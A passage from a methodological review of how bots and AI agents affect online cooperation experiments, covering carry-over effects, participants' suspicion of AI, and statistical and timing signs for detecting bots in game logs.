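People whose first partner always defected began the second game cooperating about as much as those whose partner had chosen at random, but cooperated less from the third or fourth round on. This drop lasted, while the benefit of a cooperative first partner had worn off by about the middle of the second game in Experiment 2.

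Experiment 2 gives a better estimate of the size of the effects. In Experiment 1, Harrell and Traeger paired people who had played the same kind of program, so two people who had both just played a defector could prompt each other to defect. People who had played a declared bot were also more likely to suspect that their new human partner wasn't real. Experiment 2 paired people regardless of their first partner, and this difference in suspicion disappeared. Lower empathy towards a declared bot seems to explain part of the remaining effect of labelling a partner as a bot.

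The label effect doesn't apply to undeclared bots, since participants don't know they are there. The effect of the program's strategy does apply, because it was about the same whether people believed their first partner was a bot or a person. But the comparison is with a random program, so it can't show how much a hidden bot changes later play compared with a real person in its place.

Mutzner and colleagues looked for a similar carry-over and didn't find one. After the public goods game, their participants played a single prisoner's dilemma with someone they believed had been in their group. Their choices did not differ systematically by the bot's strategy or label, although people who had contributed more in the first game were more likely to cooperate in the second. This fits their other results, since the bot had hardly changed people's contributions in the first game.

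When bots do affect the first game, deleting their data does not remove their effect on the second. A person who has spent ten rounds with a defecting bot takes that experience into the next task, even if everyone in that task is human. Researchers who run a dictator game or a trust game after a group game should treat the later game as exposed to bots too.

### Why some bots matter and others don't

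| Experiment | Bots each person played with | What people saw | Effect on people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutzner and colleagues | 1 of 3 group-mates | Group total | None detected |
| Suri and Watts | About 1 of 5 neighbours | Each neighbour's contribution | Moved towards the bot |
| Shirado and Christakis, fixed strategies | About 1 of 5 neighbours | Each neighbour's choice | Little or none |
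| Shirado and Christakis, link offers | About 1 of 5 neighbours | Each neighbour's choice | Large, in either direction |
| Ezaki and colleagues | 5, 10 or 15 of 20 players | Own travel time and a message about traffic | Moved away from the agents |
| Harrell and Traeger | The only partner | The partner's choice | Moved towards the bot and lasted into the next game |

The visibility of individual choices plausibly explains much of this pattern. A person who sees only a total of 130 tokens can't tell whether one player gave nothing or everybody gave a little less. A bot's share of the group can't be the whole explanation, because bots made up a larger share in Mutzner and colleagues' experiment than in Suri and Watts's. Visibility alone isn't enough either, since Shirado and Christakis's cooperating bots had little effect despite being visible. None of these experiments varied visibility while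 keeping the rest of the game the same, and Mutzner and colleagues call for one that does.

In another 20 games, Suri and Watts placed their four generous bots in two adjacent pairs, so that some people had two bots as neighbours. These people gave more than players with no bot neighbour but less than players with one. Suri and Watts think that people want others to contribute before they do so themselves, but are tempted to take advantage when others contribute a lot. This would make the bias from several generous bots in one group smaller than the model predicts. They did not try the same arrangement with bots that give nothing, where there is no generosity to exploit.

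In the same games, people who played with a bot's neighbours but not with the bot itself gave slightly less than people in the same positions in all-human games. The bots' generosity thus did not spread beyond their direct neighbours. This suggests that in an experiment with separate groups, damage from a bot stays inside its group. Researchers can't assume this if players change groups every round, because the bot then has new direct neighbours each time.

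*Human-machine social systems*, a review by Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024), reaches a similar conclusion about where bots are placed. It concludes that hidden bots that always cooperate can raise cooperation if they are spread out across a network or, where some people have far more links than others, placed near the centre. The finding about central placement comes from computer simulations. The review also describes two experiments with less encouraging results. In one, groups with identifiable bots did no better than human-only groups. In the other, people knew that some players were artificial but not which ones, and cooperation rose a little among the bots' direct neighbours but not significantly across the whole network.

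The bot's strategy matters most when a person has only one partner. In the first phase of both of Harrell and Traeger's experiments, cooperation stayed higher with programs that played tit for tat or always cooperated than with a program that chose at random, and programs that always defected drove it down. Cooperation also fell over time with the random program. This result is relevant to simple scripted bots, many of which would choose at random, but that phase had no human partners for comparison.

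### How far planted bots stand in for undeclared ones

Planted bots are most like undeclared ones when participants believe that everyone is human. Participants believed this in Suri and Watts's games and in most of Shirado and Christakis's, as did about half of the participants in the other two cooperation experiments. The rule-based bots also play enough like scripted bots to be a fair substitute for them.

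Bots that give everything or nothing in every round are less like AI agents, because many language models choose amounts in between and react to what others do. Scripts that only contribute also can't represent what agents might do with other options, such as punishing or rewarding. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) compared language models with people in a public goods game where players could do both. One model, Llama-3.3-70B, gave 18.7 tokens on average and people gave 18.3, so a researcher looking only at contributions would have seen little difference. But people punished 1.66 times for every reward, while all the models rewarded more often than they punished. An agent like this could weaken a punishment treatment without giving an unusual amount, and none of the experiments above tests for this. The paper also reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before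 answering, tended to become free riders, so bots that give nothing may represent them better than bots that give everything.

A different limitation of the road game is that its planted AI agents all ran on the same model with nearly the same instructions. In rooms with 15 agents, all 15 chose the same road in 80% of the rounds that Ezaki and colleagues analysed. Bot participants with different owners would probably be less uniform, and their influence on people harder to notice and learn from. A single owner running many accounts could produce behaviour much closer to that in the experiment.

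Researchers also placed their bots evenly, usually giving each group or each person exactly one. Undeclared bots are spread unevenly, so averages from experiments with planted bots describe a typical group exposed to a bot better than they describe a whole contaminated sample.

These experiments don't supply a correction factor that works for every game. When people saw only totals, one hidden bot changed their contributions by at most a few percent of the endowment. In Suri and Watts's networks, a bot's influence on people was larger than its direct effect on the average. Researchers who need a number for their own design can plant a current language model in some pilot groups, using the same screens and instructions, and compare the people in those groups with people in groups that have no planted bot. *Bot Cooperation Experiment Dataset* (Shirado, 2020) contains the code and raw records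 from all 64 networks, so others can reanalyse real groups in which the bots are known.

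## How suspecting a bot changes what people do

Planted bots change a group through the choices they make, but people may also behave differently just because they expect AI in a study, even when there is none. Rilla and colleagues call this spillover. In its most direct form, a player cooperates less or more because they suspect that a group-mate is using a language model, or that the researcher has secretly paired them with one. Spillover can also start outside the study, for example when using chatbots changes how people write, or when people come to see AI use in studies as normal.

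Suspicion of bots can affect many more groups than the bots do. At a bot share of 4%, most groups contain no bot and would otherwise play normally, but a warning about bots on the instruction page reaches every group. Deleting every bot from the data does not remove the warning's effect. To measure this effect separately from the effect of a bot's choices, researchers keep the other players the same and change only what they tell participants about them.

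### Group-mates who might use AI

*Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) reports the closest test of such a warning. In April 2026, they recruited 241 people from the University of Bonn's participant pool to play two online games, first a single round of the usual four-player public goods game and then a weakest-link game. In the weakest-link game, each player splits 20 hours between a private project and a group project. Each private hour earns the player one coin, and the group project pays every member 1.6 coins for each hour put in by the member who contributes least. If everyone puts in 20 hours, each earns 32 coins, but a player who puts in 20 hours while a group-mate puts in none earns nothing. Nobody gains by putting in less than the others do, so the difficulty is trusting them to put in a lot.

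Before each game, 161 participants read that they were not allowed to use AI. Of these, 81 also read that the other members of their group had received the same message. The other 80 also read that not every member was explicitly prohibited from using AI, so some might decide with its help. This was true, because a third set of 80 people could use AI.

| Average | Nobody may use AI | Others might use AI |
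|---|---|---|
| Contribution (0–20 tokens) | 9.53 | 7.39 |
| Contribution expected from others | 7.79 | 7.28 |
| Smallest contribution they thought others would find appropriate | 8.64 | 6.61 |
| Effort in the weakest-link game (0–20 hours) | 12.62 | 10.40 |
| Effort expected from others | 11.38 | 9.41 |
| Felt closeness to group-mates (1–11) | 6.2 | 5.0 |

Contributions were 22% lower and effort was 18% lower when others might use AI. (The paper reports 29% and 21% because it divides the same differences by the lower averages.) Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted the drop in contributions, but they had expected effort to rise, because AI advice should point out that high effort by everyone pays best.

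The effect could be much smaller or larger than 2.1 tokens, because the reported averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 4.4 tokens. The p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test. The warning was about people who take advice from AI, so a warning about bots could have a different effect.

In the public goods game, participants hardly lowered their forecasts of what others would give. But they thought others would find a smaller contribution acceptable, and they felt less close to group-mates who might use AI. In the weakest-link game, participants' forecasts of others' effort fell by about as much as their own effort did. Atella-Suri and Kube measured these beliefs after the decisions, so the data can't show which belief, if any, caused the change in behaviour.

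The share of conditional cooperators was similar in both conditions, at 73% and 80%, but those who had read that others might use AI responded more weakly to their group, adding 0.14 fewer tokens for each token the others gave.

Having a group member who uses a chatbot isn't necessarily bad for the rest of the group. Atella-Suri and Kube asked each of two chatbots 100 times for advice on the public goods game. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing 95 times. Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving nothing 43 times and giving everything 54 times.

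### Partners who are supposedly machines

Many experiments have found that people cooperate less with partners they believe are artificial, an effect often called the machine penalty. However, the review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) concludes that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation.

Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, measured how much less people give to supposed machines, using only human players. They had 1,988 MTurk workers play a 20-round public goods game in groups of four, with 20 points per round. Some groups knew that all four members were human. In others, everyone read that their three partners were computer programs. The table shows the difference in giving.

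| What players could see and do | Gap in contributions (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| See the group total | 2.4 to 4.0 points |
| See each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See contributions and reward others | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See contributions and punish others | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See contributions and do either | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewarding someone meant spending 4 points to give them 12, and punishing someone meant spending 4 points to take 12 away. Rewards and punishments each raised contributions, but only having both closed the gap between contributions to supposed machines and to supposed humans. Compared with having one option, having both raised contributions to supposed machines by 1.8 points and did not significantly change contributions to supposed humans.

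Makovi and colleagues found a possible explanation only after looking at the data. When players could only reward, those who thought their partners were machines tended to lower their contributions after receiving two or three rewards, as if testing how little they could give and still be rewarded. The possibility of punishment seems to have stopped this.

Being labelled as AI can also reduce a player's earnings. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports a game in which three players divided 12 points, and any two of them could agree on a split. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, although all 2,234 participants were human. In groups with both labels, the "AI" players earned about 18% less per round. They were left out of agreements a little more often, but most of the gap came from getting a smaller share when they were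 included.

Some participants read that the AI acted on behalf of a person. This is close to how bot participants work, since their owners collect the payment. The gap was about the same size as when participants read that the AI acted for itself, though the data can't rule out a modest difference.

### Knowing about a real bot

A bot that cooperates can make people cooperate more, but knowing that it is a bot can offset this effect. In *Beyond a binary theorizing of prosociality* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2024), people played prisoner's dilemmas with a new partner in each of 15 rounds. Cooperation was 14.3% among humans and 31.3% with partners that, unknown to participants, always cooperated. It was 32.8% when participants knew that these partners always cooperated, but only 17.3% when they also knew that the partners were bots that gained nothing from the game. Knowing this removed nearly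 all of the increase in cooperation.

That last figure comes from a separate group of 120 people, whereas the same 122 people played in the other three conditions. This group also showed less concern for others in a test after the game. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the bots, but these people may have been less cooperative from the start.

In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) compared hidden and disclosed bots in three studies with 975 people from Prolific. In each round of a modified trust game, a "selector" could keep 10 points or invest them in one of two candidates, who had each sent a message. In the mixed groups, half of the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o.

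In the first study, the bots were hidden. They returned 19.1 points on average and human candidates returned 11.4, yet selectors chose bots in 41% of rounds and humans in 45%. Selectors expected 13.7 points from the bots and 12.8 from the humans. Jiang and colleagues conclude that selectors attributed the bots' generosity to humans and the humans' lack of generosity to bots. Hidden bots can therefore distort what participants believe about people even if nobody suspects that bots are present.

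In the second study, Jiang and colleagues told everyone that some candidates could be bots, and half of the groups also saw an icon marking each bot. In the groups with icons, selectors chose bots 36% of the time and humans 53% in the first two rounds, although they did not expect the bots to return less. By the second half of the game, they chose bots 54% of the time and humans 39%. In the groups without icons, selectors again chose the two about equally often. In a longer version with 18 rounds, selectors came to prefer the bots even without icons, though some stopped investing.

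### Describing an opponent in a competition

Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, separated the effect of how the opponent was described from the effect of the opponent itself. Their 1,395 Prolific participants played 30 rounds of an auction for a prize of 100 points. Two players kept raising a shared bid, each paid their own final bid, and only the higher bidder won the prize. The opponent was a person, an AI trained to imitate people or an AI trained to play optimally. Participants were truthfully told which type they faced, that two types were equally likely, or only that they faced "an opponent".

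The typical closing price was 56 points when people faced a human and had no information about the opponent. It was 6.7 points higher when they were told the opponent was or might be human, and 8.8 points lower when they were told it was an AI trained to play optimally. Telling them only that it was "an AI", or that it was an AI trained to imitate people, had no detectable effect. Actually facing either AI lowered the price by about 9 points, so the description could change the price almost as much as the opponent did.

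These are effects of what participants were told about their opponent, which they may not have believed. After the game, 61.4% of those who had been truthfully told that their opponent was human guessed that it had been an AI. Ferraz and Houf assigned descriptions to whole recruitment sessions, so other differences between sessions might explain part of the effects.

### Why the results disagree

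The number of suspected machines seems to matter. Makovi and colleagues found a large drop in cooperation when all three partners were supposedly machines and no drop when only one or two were. In the study described above, Mutzner and colleagues also found no detectable effect of labelling one of three group-mates as an AI. This may be because people still have someone to cooperate with when at least one partner is human.

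The Bonn result doesn't fit this pattern, because contributions fell even though participants knew only that some group-mates might use AI. The confidence interval is wide, so chance could explain part of the difference. The date could also matter. Makovi and colleagues finished collecting data just before ChatGPT's release and described machines as "computer programs that make decisions". Someone reading that description in 2026 probably imagines something more capable than their participants did.

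Evidence is also mixed on whether people change their behaviour when they only suspect they are playing a bot. Atella-Suri and Kube cite an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues in which fairness, trust and cooperation fell when people knew that an AI was deciding for their partner, but not when they were unsure. Ferraz and Houf's estimates combine cases where the opponent was known to be a bot with cases where it was only possible, so they can't settle the question.

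The type of game determines which beliefs about AI matter. In a public goods game, people may care whether a partner benefits from their generosity or shares their sense of obligation. In an auction, they may care whether the opponent can be beaten, which could be why the words "play optimally" had an effect and "an AI" did not. Communication can matter too. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) found that players who could send messages in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperated about 8 percentage points more with an AI than with a person. That difference includes the effect of the AI's own choices and messages.

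Feedback corrects a prejudice only if the two conflict. Jiang and colleagues' bots were more generous than the humans, and the icons let selectors notice this. In the bargaining game, the "AI" players were ordinary people with no special trait for feedback to reveal, and the earnings gap hardly changed over ten rounds. In Makovi and colleagues' groups, feedback may even have confirmed the prejudice. Everyone believed they were playing with machines and gave less, so everyone saw low contributions.

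### What suspicion does to a treatment effect

None of these experiments tested a CAPTCHA or any other visible bot check. Rilla and colleagues warn that tighter controls may increase spillover by making participants think about AI. If a check has the same effect as the message in the Bonn experiment, it could lower contributions by a couple of tokens, more than bots on a platform like Prolific would usually change the average.

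Suppose that a share *s* of participants suspect a bot, and that suspicion changes their contributions by δ tokens. With the subscripts T and C for the treatment and the control condition, and τ for the effect on people who suspect nothing,

$$\text{observed effect} = \tau + s_T\,\delta_T - s_C\,\delta_C.$$

If suspecting a bot lowers a participant's contribution by 2 tokens in both conditions, but 60% of participants are suspicious in the treatment and 30% in the control, a true effect of 3 tokens shrinks to 2.4. Having 20% random bots in the sample would shrink the effect by the same amount. Suspicion rates could easily differ in this way if only one condition has a chat function, shows individual contributions or makes people wait longer.

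Suspicion can bias a result even when it is equally common in every condition. In Makovi and colleagues' experiment, the gap was roughly 3.2 points when players saw only the total and 0.4 when they could both reward and punish, using the midpoint of each interval. If half of the participants in both conditions believed that all their partners were machines, combining rewards and punishments would appear 0.5 × (3.2 − 0.4) = 1.4 points more effective than it is among people who believe their partners are human. The assumption is extreme, but the example shows that suspicion can make a treatment look better as well as worse.

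The simplest protection is to use the same warnings and checks in every condition and to put them before random assignment. Researchers can measure the effect of their own warning by randomising it in a pilot. If decisions vary as much as they did in the Bonn data, the pilot needs about 185 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.1-token drop in a single decision.

If a study bans AI, telling participants that everyone received the same instruction is probably better than leaving them to wonder. But Atella-Suri and Kube had no condition that left AI unmentioned, so the ban itself may also have lowered contributions. Promising that all players are human is riskier, because the promise may be false and many of Ferraz and Houf's participants did not believe it even when it was true.

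### Measuring suspicion without raising it

Any question about bots or AI can make participants suspect bots, so the safest time to ask is after the last decision. Atella-Suri and Kube put their AI questionnaire after the games. Ferraz and Houf asked about attitudes to AI before the auction, which may have contributed to the high level of suspicion among their participants, who also had to pass a CAPTCHA to enter.

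Researchers can learn more by starting with an open question, such as what participants thought of the other players, before mentioning AI. They can then ask how many of the group-mates were probably human. This gives more information than a choice between "human" and "AI", which may itself encourage people to answer "AI". In Ferraz and Houf's study, 67% of those who had faced a human guessed that it was an AI, as did 90% of those who had faced an AI. The level of suspicion in a single condition is therefore not very informative, and comparing conditions is more useful.

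Answers given after the game don't show what people believed while they were playing. A researcher who needs to know can ask a random subset of groups about their beliefs halfway through. If those groups' later contributions differ from those of the other groups, the question has changed behaviour.

In the Bonn public goods game, the warning clearly changed what participants thought others would find appropriate, but not what they expected others to give. Asking about appropriate contributions, without mentioning AI, may therefore reveal spillover that asking about expected contributions misses, though it can't show that AI was the reason.

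Excluding participants who suspect a bot can create a new bias. People may become suspicious because of the treatment or because a group-mate played strangely, so removing them can leave the conditions with different kinds of people. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting the level of suspicion in each condition.

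## Signs of bots in the recorded decisions

Researchers can search the game's log for signs of bots after everyone has left, which avoids the risk that asking players about bots will change how they play. For each account, the log usually records the contribution in every round, what the rest of the group gave, how long the player took to decide, and a network address with an approximate location. Bots may leave suspicious patterns in any of these records, but so do many people, so a pattern is weak evidence until a researcher knows how often humans produce it.

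### Following the group

The most natural test uses conditional cooperation. For each player, the researcher fits a straight line that predicts the player's contribution from the others' average contribution in the previous round. The slope measures how strongly the player follows the group:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\sum (x_t-\bar{x})(y_t-\bar{y})}{\sum (x_t-\bar{x})^2},$$

where $y_t$ is the player's contribution in round *t* and $x_t$ is the others' average in the round before. Ten rounds give nine pairs of numbers, because nobody has seen any contributions before round 1.

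The three records below are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, all three players face group-mates whose average falls by one point per round.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others' average in the previous round | – | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Conditional cooperator | 12 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
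| Free rider | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random bot | 7 | 16 | 13 | 3 | 5 | 19 | 11 | 0 | 8 | 14 |

The others' average has a mean of 8 over the nine pairs, so its deviations run from 4 to −4, and their squares sum to 60. For the conditional cooperator, multiplying each deviation by the contribution in the same column and adding the products gives 4 × 10 + 3 × 9 + 2 × 9 + 1 × 8 + 0 × 6 − 1 × 6 − 2 × 5 − 3 × 4 − 4 × 4 = 49. The slope is 49/60, or 0.82. The same sum is 0 for the free rider and 23 for the random bot. The spread in the next table is the standard deviation of all ten contributions.

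| | Mean | Slope (95% confidence interval) | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 7.3 | 0.82 (0.67 to 0.96) | 2.7 |
| Free rider | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random bot | 9.6 | 0.38 (−1.7 to 2.4) | 6.0 |

The random bot ignores its group, but its slope is 0.38 because nine pairs are too few to average out its noise. With these group-mates, about a quarter of random bots would have a slope above 0.5 by chance. *Cooperation in the face of disaster* uses a common rule to classify people by their fitted lines. A line that stays below half of the endowment indicates a free rider, one that stays above half indicates an unconditional cooperator, and one that rises across the halfway mark indicates a conditional cooperator. The random bot's line rises from 6.8 to 14.5, so it would be classed as a conditional cooperator under this rule.

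An AI agent can pass the test without relying on chance. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, asked language models from the Qwen 2.5 family how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. The slopes were 0.12 to 0.23 for a small model, 0.25 to 0.34 for a medium one and 0.47 to 0.70 for the largest, which is close to the 0.5 to 0.7 that Teo cites for human conditional cooperators. In games with a yes-or-no choice, the equivalent of the slope is the difference between a player's cooperation rates after the partner has cooperated and after the partner has defected. Affonso found a gap of 88 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1 point for GPT-5 Nano. Llama 3.3 70B did the opposite of most people, cooperating in 14% of choices after cooperation and 22% after defection. A negative slope is therefore a more unusual sign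 than a flat one, though it too can arise by chance in a short record.

A simple script can also pass. Mutzner and colleagues planted a bot programmed to match the group's previous average, which would give it a slope close to 1.

Many people have flat slopes, meaning that their contributions change little with what others give. *The signaling role of feedback in the repeated public goods game* classed only 53% of 96 players as conditional cooperators, with 21% as free riders and 26% as neither. *When cooperation begets cooperation* cites an experiment in which a quarter of players gave most of their points whatever the others did. In the experiment by Mutzner and colleagues, people saw only the group's total and followed it only weakly, so a cutoff from a game with visible individual contributions would flag a large share of them as bots.

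### Why a bot that always gives zero is undetectable from its choices

A human free rider who gives nothing in all ten rounds leaves the same row of zeros as a bot programmed to give nothing, so no statistic calculated from those rows can distinguish the two. Adding rounds does not help if both keep giving nothing.

When bots and humans make the same decisions, the chance that a player who made them is a bot depends only on how many of each the sample contains. Suppose that 2% of 1,000 participants are bots that always give 0, and that 20% of the humans also always give 0. The sample then contains 20 of these bots and 196 of these humans, so a participant who always gives 0 has about a 9% chance of being a bot. Only other information, such as decision times or the account's history, can change that figure.

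Bots that always give 20 or always give 10 pose the same problem, but fewer people play this way, so a bot is a more likely explanation.

### Spread, repetition and round numbers

The clearest sign of the random bot is its spread of 6.0. A script that picks any whole number from 0 to 20 with equal probability has an expected spread of 6.1, and most people who lower their contributions along with their group vary much less. But a confused player, or one testing how the game works, may vary just as much.

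The decisions of AI agents are more likely to vary too little. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, groups running one model gave exactly half of their points at the start and end of every run, and groups running either of two other models gave all of theirs. Teo measured a relative dispersion of 0.109 for a single model with fixed settings and 0.179 for a mix of several models and settings, compared with 0.200 for people. A sample with many agents from different owners could therefore look almost as varied as a human one. A cluster of accounts at one unusual value may be the most suspicious pattern in a log, because it suggests several copies of the same program.

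Round numbers help mainly to rule out scripts that pick contributions at random. Only five of the 21 possible contributions are multiples of five, so a random script enters one about 24% of the time. The chance that it does so in at least eight of ten rounds is about 3 in 10,000. A player who enters only 5, 10 or 15 is almost certainly not a random script, but could easily be a person who likes round numbers or a language model that gives half every time.

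### Decline and the last round

Most language models don't reproduce the human decline in contributions. Teo compared 360 combinations of model and settings with human players whose contributions had fallen by 0.91 tokens per round. The steepest fall for any combination was 0.63 tokens per round, and contributions rose slightly on average for every model size. But a script can easily imitate the decline. In the benchmark, contributions from simple programs that followed the group as human conditional cooperators do fell from 48% of the endowment to 7%.

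The last round gives one extra number per player, the difference between the final contribution and those just before it. A fixed script shows no drop, and Teo's largest model also kept giving its usual amount at all but one setting, even when told which round was the last. Stronger models behaved very differently in Affonso's repeated games:

| Model | Early in the game | Last round |
|---|---|---|
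| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% in round 1 | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% in round 1, above 54% through round 9 | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 3% in every round | Below 3% |

Affonso puts human cooperation in the last round of such games at 10% to 20%, so a sample in which everyone or no one defects at the end would be odd. A single player's last-round choice is very weak evidence of a bot, since people who have been giving nothing can't give less, and some generous people keep giving to the end.

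Bots can also respond differently from people when experimental conditions change. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found that people cooperated considerably more with a fixed partner than with changing partners. Most of the open models it tested either cooperated a lot in both cases or cooperated more when partners changed. Letting players punish one another usually raises contributions among people, but it lowered last-round contributions in four of the nine models for which the benchmark could make the comparison. A missing or reversed human effect is a reason to look closer if the effect is well established, but unclear instructions or a small sample could also explain why it is missing.

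### Test rounds with one best choice

In an ordinary public goods game, giving nothing and giving everything are both reasonable, so neither shows whether a player understands the rules. A researcher can add rounds in which the same choice is best for the player and for the group. If the pot in a four-player game is multiplied by 6, each contributed point returns 1.5 points to every member, including the contributor, so everyone should give all 20 of their points. If the pot is multiplied by 0.8, each point returns only 0.2 to every member, so everyone should give 0.

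The simplest statistic is how far each choice is from the best one. If the best choice is 20 in one round and 0 in another, a script that always enters the same number can pass at most one of them. A script that picks whole numbers from 0 to 20 at random passes both about 2% of the time, even if the researcher accepts 18 to 20 in the first and 0 to 2 in the second.

Changing the payoffs of a familiar game can expose some weaker AI agents, which play as if the usual payoffs applied, but strong agents will probably pass this check. In one version of the benchmark's repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always paid more than defecting, yet three of ten models still defected in the last round. In an ultimatum game where rejecting an offer paid 40 points, the model Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even those of 10. Only one of the twelve models, all of which ran on a single consumer graphics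 card, began rejecting offers at the right point.

Confused people also fail such rounds, and some are still confused after passing the comprehension questions, as Strømland and colleagues pointed out. Failure therefore shows that a player's ordinary choices are hard to interpret, whether the player is a person or a bot, and passing doesn't prove that the player is human. Test rounds work best after the main game, where they can't change how people play it.

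Researchers can also randomise the order of the options for each participant and check whether it affects choices, which needs no extra rounds. In the benchmark, swapping the order of two options, with the same wording and payoffs, reduced cooperation by 58 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and by 40 for Llama 3.1. People also react to order, so this comparison needs a human baseline, and it can only reveal a problem in the sample, not identify individual bots.

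### Decision times

We expect people to take longest to decide in the first rounds, while they are still working out what to do, and to slow down again after a surprise, such as a sudden fall in a group-mate's contributions. A script with a fixed delay takes the same time in every round, and one with a random delay varies regardless of the round or the difficulty of the decision. Researchers can therefore compare each player's early and late decision times, and their times after ordinary and surprising rounds.

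Rilla and colleagues recorded how long nine AI agents spent on each of five text boxes in a survey. The table shows the median time in seconds over 40 runs for five of the agents.

| Agent | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Box 4 | Box 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Browser Use | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Manus 1.6 Lite | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.1 |
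| Perplexity Comet | 22.9 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| GPT Agent | 35.4 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |

A minimum response time would catch Manus, because no person can read a question and type an answer in a tenth of a second. But GPT Agent and Comet start slowly and speed up, much as a person learning a game would. Ministral looks steady, although medians over 40 runs can hide much variation within each run. Rilla and colleagues found that agents built entirely from freely available parts were closer in timing to the 3,242 humans than the larger commercial agents were. Their study measured how long agents took to write text, so its times don't carry over to a game in which players enter one number.

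Humans can look like scripts too. Someone who has decided to give 10 every round may click through at a steady pace because there is nothing left to think about. Others leave the computer for a minute or have a slow connection.

### The reaction-time study

The best-known attempt to find bots by their timing comes from Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* They suspected several of 39 Prolific participants in an attention task called the Posner cueing task, in which a cue hints at where a target will appear and people respond to the target as fast as they can. They took the average and standard deviation of the real reaction times and generated artificial ones from a bell curve, each independent of the last. Then they compared every participant with the simulation on three markers:

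- Human reaction times usually have a long tail of slow responses. The simulated ones were symmetrical.
- People's times usually vary more in conditions where they are slower. The simulated times did not.
- One human reaction time is usually related to the next. The simulated times were unrelated.

Several participants resembled the simulation on some of these markers, though not always the same ones. Van der Stigchel and colleagues called on researchers to check all online reaction-time data this way, including data already published.

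A match with the simulation doesn't prove that a participant was a bot, because the simulation assumes that bots draw independent times from a bell curve, and nobody had observed a real bot doing this. The study also had no participants known to be bots and no group known to be human, so it could not measure how many humans match the simulation. If each marker picked out 5% of humans independently, 14% of humans would match on at least one, which is between five and six people in a sample of 39. Such chance matches would be scattered over different people.

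As described earlier, the team dropped its claim after *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* made the comparison with people tested offline. Rothschild and colleagues included the letter in their criticism of unsupported claims about AI contamination.

Evidence from a real agent makes the markers look even weaker. *An AI agent can complete the Attention Network Test* compared a purpose-built agent with 796 people on a different attention task. After seven rounds of revision, the distribution of the agent's reaction times was within the human range on two measures of shape. The agent could still be distinguished from people because its consecutive times were too closely related, the opposite of what the simulation predicts, and because its times formed two separate peaks, as it sometimes failed to detect the target.

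These markers also need far more data than a cooperation game provides. Van der Stigchel and colleagues simulated 200 trials per condition. With ten decisions from one player, the correlation between consecutive decision times could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.6 by chance, which covers nearly every value a researcher is likely to see.

### Accounts that resemble one another

Two accounts with nearly the same sequence of contributions may belong to one owner. A simple measure of similarity is the average difference between their contributions in each round. A match is more suspicious when the sequence is rare. Two independent random scripts would produce the same ten contributions about once in 17 trillion tries, so an exact match between two irregular sequences almost certainly has a common cause. But a sample of 400 people, 20% of whom always give 0, contains 3,160 identical pairs even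 if it includes no bots.

Researchers should also compare accounts from different groups, because people in the same group often end up with similar sequences of decisions by following one another. Two copies of the same AI agent in different groups may respond to different histories, so their sequences may differ even if they follow the same rules.

Identical patterns can also come from people working together. Two experiments with 970 MTurk workers in 2022 measured this kind of collusion. In each of ten periods, workers in groups of six chose one number from a list of ten. Each list had nine numbers unique to that worker and one that was on everyone's list. Workers earned a bonus when they and at least one group-mate chose the common number. A worker who wasn't sharing information would choose it 10% of the time, so a long run of successes was evidence of collusion.

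When workers could earn up to $2 in bonuses and the instructions didn't permit communication, they chose the common number 10.15% of the time, showing no sign of collusion. When the instructions allowed communication, eight accounts chose that number in all ten periods. Their written answers were almost identical, which suggests one person with several accounts. When the maximum bonus was $25, 11 of 320 workers (3.4%) chose the common number at least nine times. They described their strategies in different words, which fits better with separate people colluding, though the design could not rule out one person with several accounts.

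In a public goods game, how collusion for money would look depends on how many people collude. With a return of 0.4 per point, two colluders together get back only 0.8 points for each point one of them gives, so they do best by giving nothing. Three colluders get back 1.2 points and do best by giving everything. Two colluding friends could therefore look like free-riding bots, and three could look like generous ones. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two friends are enough to keep up perfect cooperation.

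### Shared addresses and locations

Researchers can check for accounts that share a network address or exact location, which is especially worrying when the accounts are in the same group. But couples, flatmates, students in one dormitory and customers of one mobile network can share an address too. Many people use a virtual private network (VPN), which replaces their address with that of a server.

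Checking for shared addresses also misses many cases. In the 2022 experiments, all eight accounts with nearly identical answers had different addresses, and so did the 11 likely colluders. In *Automated Bot Detection Using Bayesian Latent Class Models in Online Surveys*, Roman, Brandt and Miller (2022) consider shared locations no longer a reliable sign, because free tools can hide them. A shared address is best treated as a reason to compare the two accounts' decisions and times.

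### Combining the signs in a latent-class model

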